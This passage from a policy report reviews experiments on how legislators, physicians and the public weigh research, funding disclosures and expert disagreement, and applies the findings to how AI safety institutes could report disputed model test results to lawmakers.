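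The team then ran three experiments in a northern state, each with about 200 legislators. A college's lobbyist or the president of a trade association emailed them research on education funding, and the team counted how many legislators tweeted their support. None of these approaches worked either.

Camp and colleagues suggest that nonpartisan staff have a credibility advantage. That is plausible, but the direct comparison involved only one staffer and one advocate, who may also have differed in skill or charm. The advocate was campaigning for veterans rather than selling a product. All the lobbying also took place after the bills were drafted, whereas a company may have the most influence during drafting.

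If the advantage is real, an institute could reach members through people they already trust. AISI could explain its recount to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, whose analysts could then brief MPs of every party. CAISI could do the same with the Congressional Research Service.

### Regular contact, and what each party cites

Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested a longer relationship between congressional offices and researchers in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*. They randomly assigned 96 offices to two groups. In one group, a trained adviser asked staff what evidence they needed on child and family policy, then arranged meetings with researchers who could supply it. The other group received only publicly available material.

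Over six months, about 23 percent more offices in the first group introduced bills that mentioned research. Their staff also valued research 7 percent more highly as a way to understand issues, but no more highly as a direct basis for policy or as support for an argument.

The team counted any bill that cited evidence or called for a new study, so the count does not show whether the bills described the evidence correctly. The researchers in the trial could meet congressional staff freely, whereas a CAISI scientist would need permission, and a single closed briefing offers much less than months of contact. To build this kind of relationship, an institute would probably have to appoint a liaison officer with standing authority to answer factual questions.

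Contact with one party's offices may do little to inform the other's. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy*, Furnas, LaPira and Wang examined 49,345 congressional committee documents and 191,118 documents from American think tanks with a clear political leaning. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite science as those from Republican-controlled committees. Two think-tank reports on the minimum wage, one from the left and one from the right, cited 62 papers between them, only one of which appeared in both.

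Committees cited most papers only once, so both parties could not have cited them. Among papers cited at least twice, committees from both parties cited 31 percent, compared with about 59 percent if party had made no difference. A later study by the same group, described in Northwestern University's *Bipartisan-cited science is powerful but rare*, found that the papers both sides use are mostly prominent and are more often about economics than about race or climate policy.

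These are counts of citations, so they can't show what anyone read or understood. Committee documents also include witnesses' written statements, so some of the citations will be the witnesses' own. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 people who work in or around government. They found that 96 percent of the Democrats at least partly trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64 percent of the Republicans. An institute that relies on its scientific standing alone will therefore persuade some readers much less than others. It can help by sending both parties the same report at the same time and showing the test itself, including examples that a sceptical member can judge.

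### Error margins or sample sizes?

Technical staff usually express uncertainty as a range. Vivalt and Coville (2023, *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*) tested whether readers use that range by surveying 400 people, mostly at events and offices of two international development banks. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were aid professionals or researchers. Each person predicted how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw new results, and then predicted again.

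There is a standard rule for how far a new result should move someone:

new estimate = old estimate + *k* × (new result − old estimate),

where *k* = *v*₀ ÷ (*v*₀ + *v*₁). Here *v*₀ is the variance of the person's existing belief, a measure of how unsure they are, and *v*₁ is the variance of the new result. Suppose an official expects a gain of 2 points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a study reports a gain of 6. If the study's standard error is also 1, *k* is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4. If the standard error is 3, *k* is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1 and the estimate should rise only to 2.4.

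Respondents paid too little attention to this difference and changed their views more after good news than after bad. Together, the two biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than the rule implies, with a range of uncertainty 31 percent too narrow. Researchers were no less biased than policymakers, so statistical training was evidently not enough to prevent the biases.

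Respondents did better when Vivalt and Coville gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. That suggests AISI should write "40 harmful answers to 1,000 requests" before, or instead of, "4.0 percent, plus or minus 1.2". The joint assessment of Kimi K3 similarly reported one complete attack in ten attempts. However, a sample size helps readers judge only chance error, so staff have to explain in words whether the requests resembled those of real attackers.

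The respondents were judging hypothetical aid programmes that most of them presumably wanted to succeed. A legislator might be more suspicious of good news about a company's product.

### Does naming the funder help?

Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American internists to read summaries of trials of three invented drugs. The researchers varied the quality of each trial and whether the summary named a drug company as the funder, named the National Institutes of Health (NIH), or didn't mention funding.

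Compared with no label, a label disclosing industry funding multiplied by 0.68 the odds that a physician would be more willing to prescribe the drug. A strong trial design multiplied those odds by 3.07 compared with a middling one. If half of the physicians would otherwise have been willing, the label would reduce that to about 40 percent and the stronger design would raise it to about 75 percent. Trial design therefore affected physicians' willingness more than the industry label did. NEJM Clinician noted that NIH funding inspired the most confidence of the three kinds of disclosure.

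The label lowered physicians' confidence in strong trials as much as in weak ones. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health law centre at Harvard, the researchers thought that a trial's rigour should matter more than its funding. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012), published in NEJM, defended the physicians. Sponsored trials favour the sponsor's product more often than other trials do, so some extra doubt is reasonable, but less is warranted for a well-designed trial. The physicians knew that the drugs were fictional and that the study was about funding, which may have exaggerated their reaction.

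Disclosure can also change how advisers behave. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had volunteers guess the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance. Each guesser received advice from someone who had looked at the jar closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this incentive, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough. Their average guess rose from about $17 to about $18, and disclosure left them slightly worse off.

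Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate, and they may exaggerate further because they expect the listener to discount what they say. A later experiment by the same team on house prices had a similar result. Disclosure helped in some other experiments, but Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that many of these made it unrealistically obvious that the adviser was lying.

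In the coin experiment, the guessers knew that the advice was probably too high but had no second figure, so they had to guess how much to discount it. A government report can supply a second figure. A committee that sees Larkfield's count of 10 harmful answers next to the institute's count of 40 doesn't have to guess. Larkfield would also find it harder to exaggerate if it expected a recount. Naming the funder is worthwhile, but the warning "the company funded this test" alone leaves readers to work out the discount themselves, so where possible it should appear beside an independent result.

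### Equal space can make a lopsided dispute look even

An agency that wants to appear neutral may print only each side's position. Koehler (2016) tested how this affects readers' sense of how far experts agree. All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of a question, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side.

People who read the two comments saw less agreement among the experts. They were also worse at telling questions with a strong consensus from questions without one, and less likely to think experts agreed enough to guide government policy. They could see the full count the whole time, so an agency can't rely on a tally to undo the effect of two equally long statements.

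The readers were members of the public judging how many experts agreed. The Larkfield case has only two counts, and the reason they differ is what matters. Koehler's result still supports adding a short verdict, as CAISI did when it commented on Z.ai's coding claim. The institute could write, "The company's count is too low if answers with one step missing are harmful. We think they are, for the following reason."

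Internal dissent carries the same risk. If nine reviewers agree and one objects, a file with one statement from each side could make the agency look evenly divided. The solution is to print the dissent in full and state how many reviewers held each view, and in which disciplines. The count won't remove the distortion entirely, but readers can't correct for the distortion without it. The shared document on aducanumab gave no such count, so its readers may have made the opposite mistake of taking Massie for a lone dissenter.

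### Do scientists lose credibility by recommending a policy?

Many scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear that people will stop trusting their findings. Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested this on 1,235 American adults, who each read one of six statements by a fictional climate scientist. The statements ranged from pure information to support for a particular policy. The scientist's credibility fell only when he called for more nuclear power plants, not when he called for limits on power plants' carbon dioxide emissions. None of the statements changed people's trust in climate scientists generally.

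Beall and colleagues (2017) ran a similar experiment about influenza, marijuana, climate change and severe weather with 2,453 adults. Recommending a solution raised the scientist's credibility in some versions and lowered it in one. Credibility seems to depend more on what a scientist recommends than on whether the scientist recommends anything.

Taking sides in an election is riskier. In a study of 4,260 Americans, Zhang (2023) showed some participants that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted the journal much less and asked for its articles on vaccines less often. Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion of it.

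The readers in all three experiments were members of the public, and none of the scientists was a government official. An AISI official's call for compulsory testing could resemble either a scientist's view on emissions or a political endorsement, depending on whether the parties already disagreed about it. The experiments therefore only weakly support the idea that any recommendation destroys a scientist's credibility. Neutrality is still a good reason for staff to report only their findings, or at most a conditional statement about a threshold, however much readers trust them.

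### What nobody has tested

None of these experiments showed legislators a dispute between a government agency and a company. Camp and colleagues came closest, but the staffer and advocate in their experiment agreed. No published experiment appears to have tested how lawmakers read a report by an AI institute. Advice on the format of such reports therefore has to rely on studies of doctors, aid officials and the general public, who have different incentives from lawmakers and usually more time.

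A direct test would use three versions of the Larkfield report: one with only the institute's finding, one with both counts side by side, and one with both counts and a verdict. Researchers would give each reader one version at random, then ask what each side had found and why the counts differed. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50 to 65 percent, they would need about 170 readers for each version, or about 510 in all. That is nearly as many people as there are members of Congress, so most of the readers would have to be legislative aides, who are a reasonable substitute because they read most reports first.

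The researchers should measure support for a law separately from understanding, since a member can understand a report perfectly and still vote the same way. Party loyalty, voters' opinions and the cost of a bill all legitimately affect a vote. In Brazil, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2020), in *How Research Affects Policy*, worked with 2,150 municipalities and found that mayors would pay to learn research results and changed their beliefs when they did. In one experiment, mayors who learned that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes were about 10 percentage points more likely to have their towns send such letters. But the letters were cheap, and no company was telling the mayors that the research was wrong.
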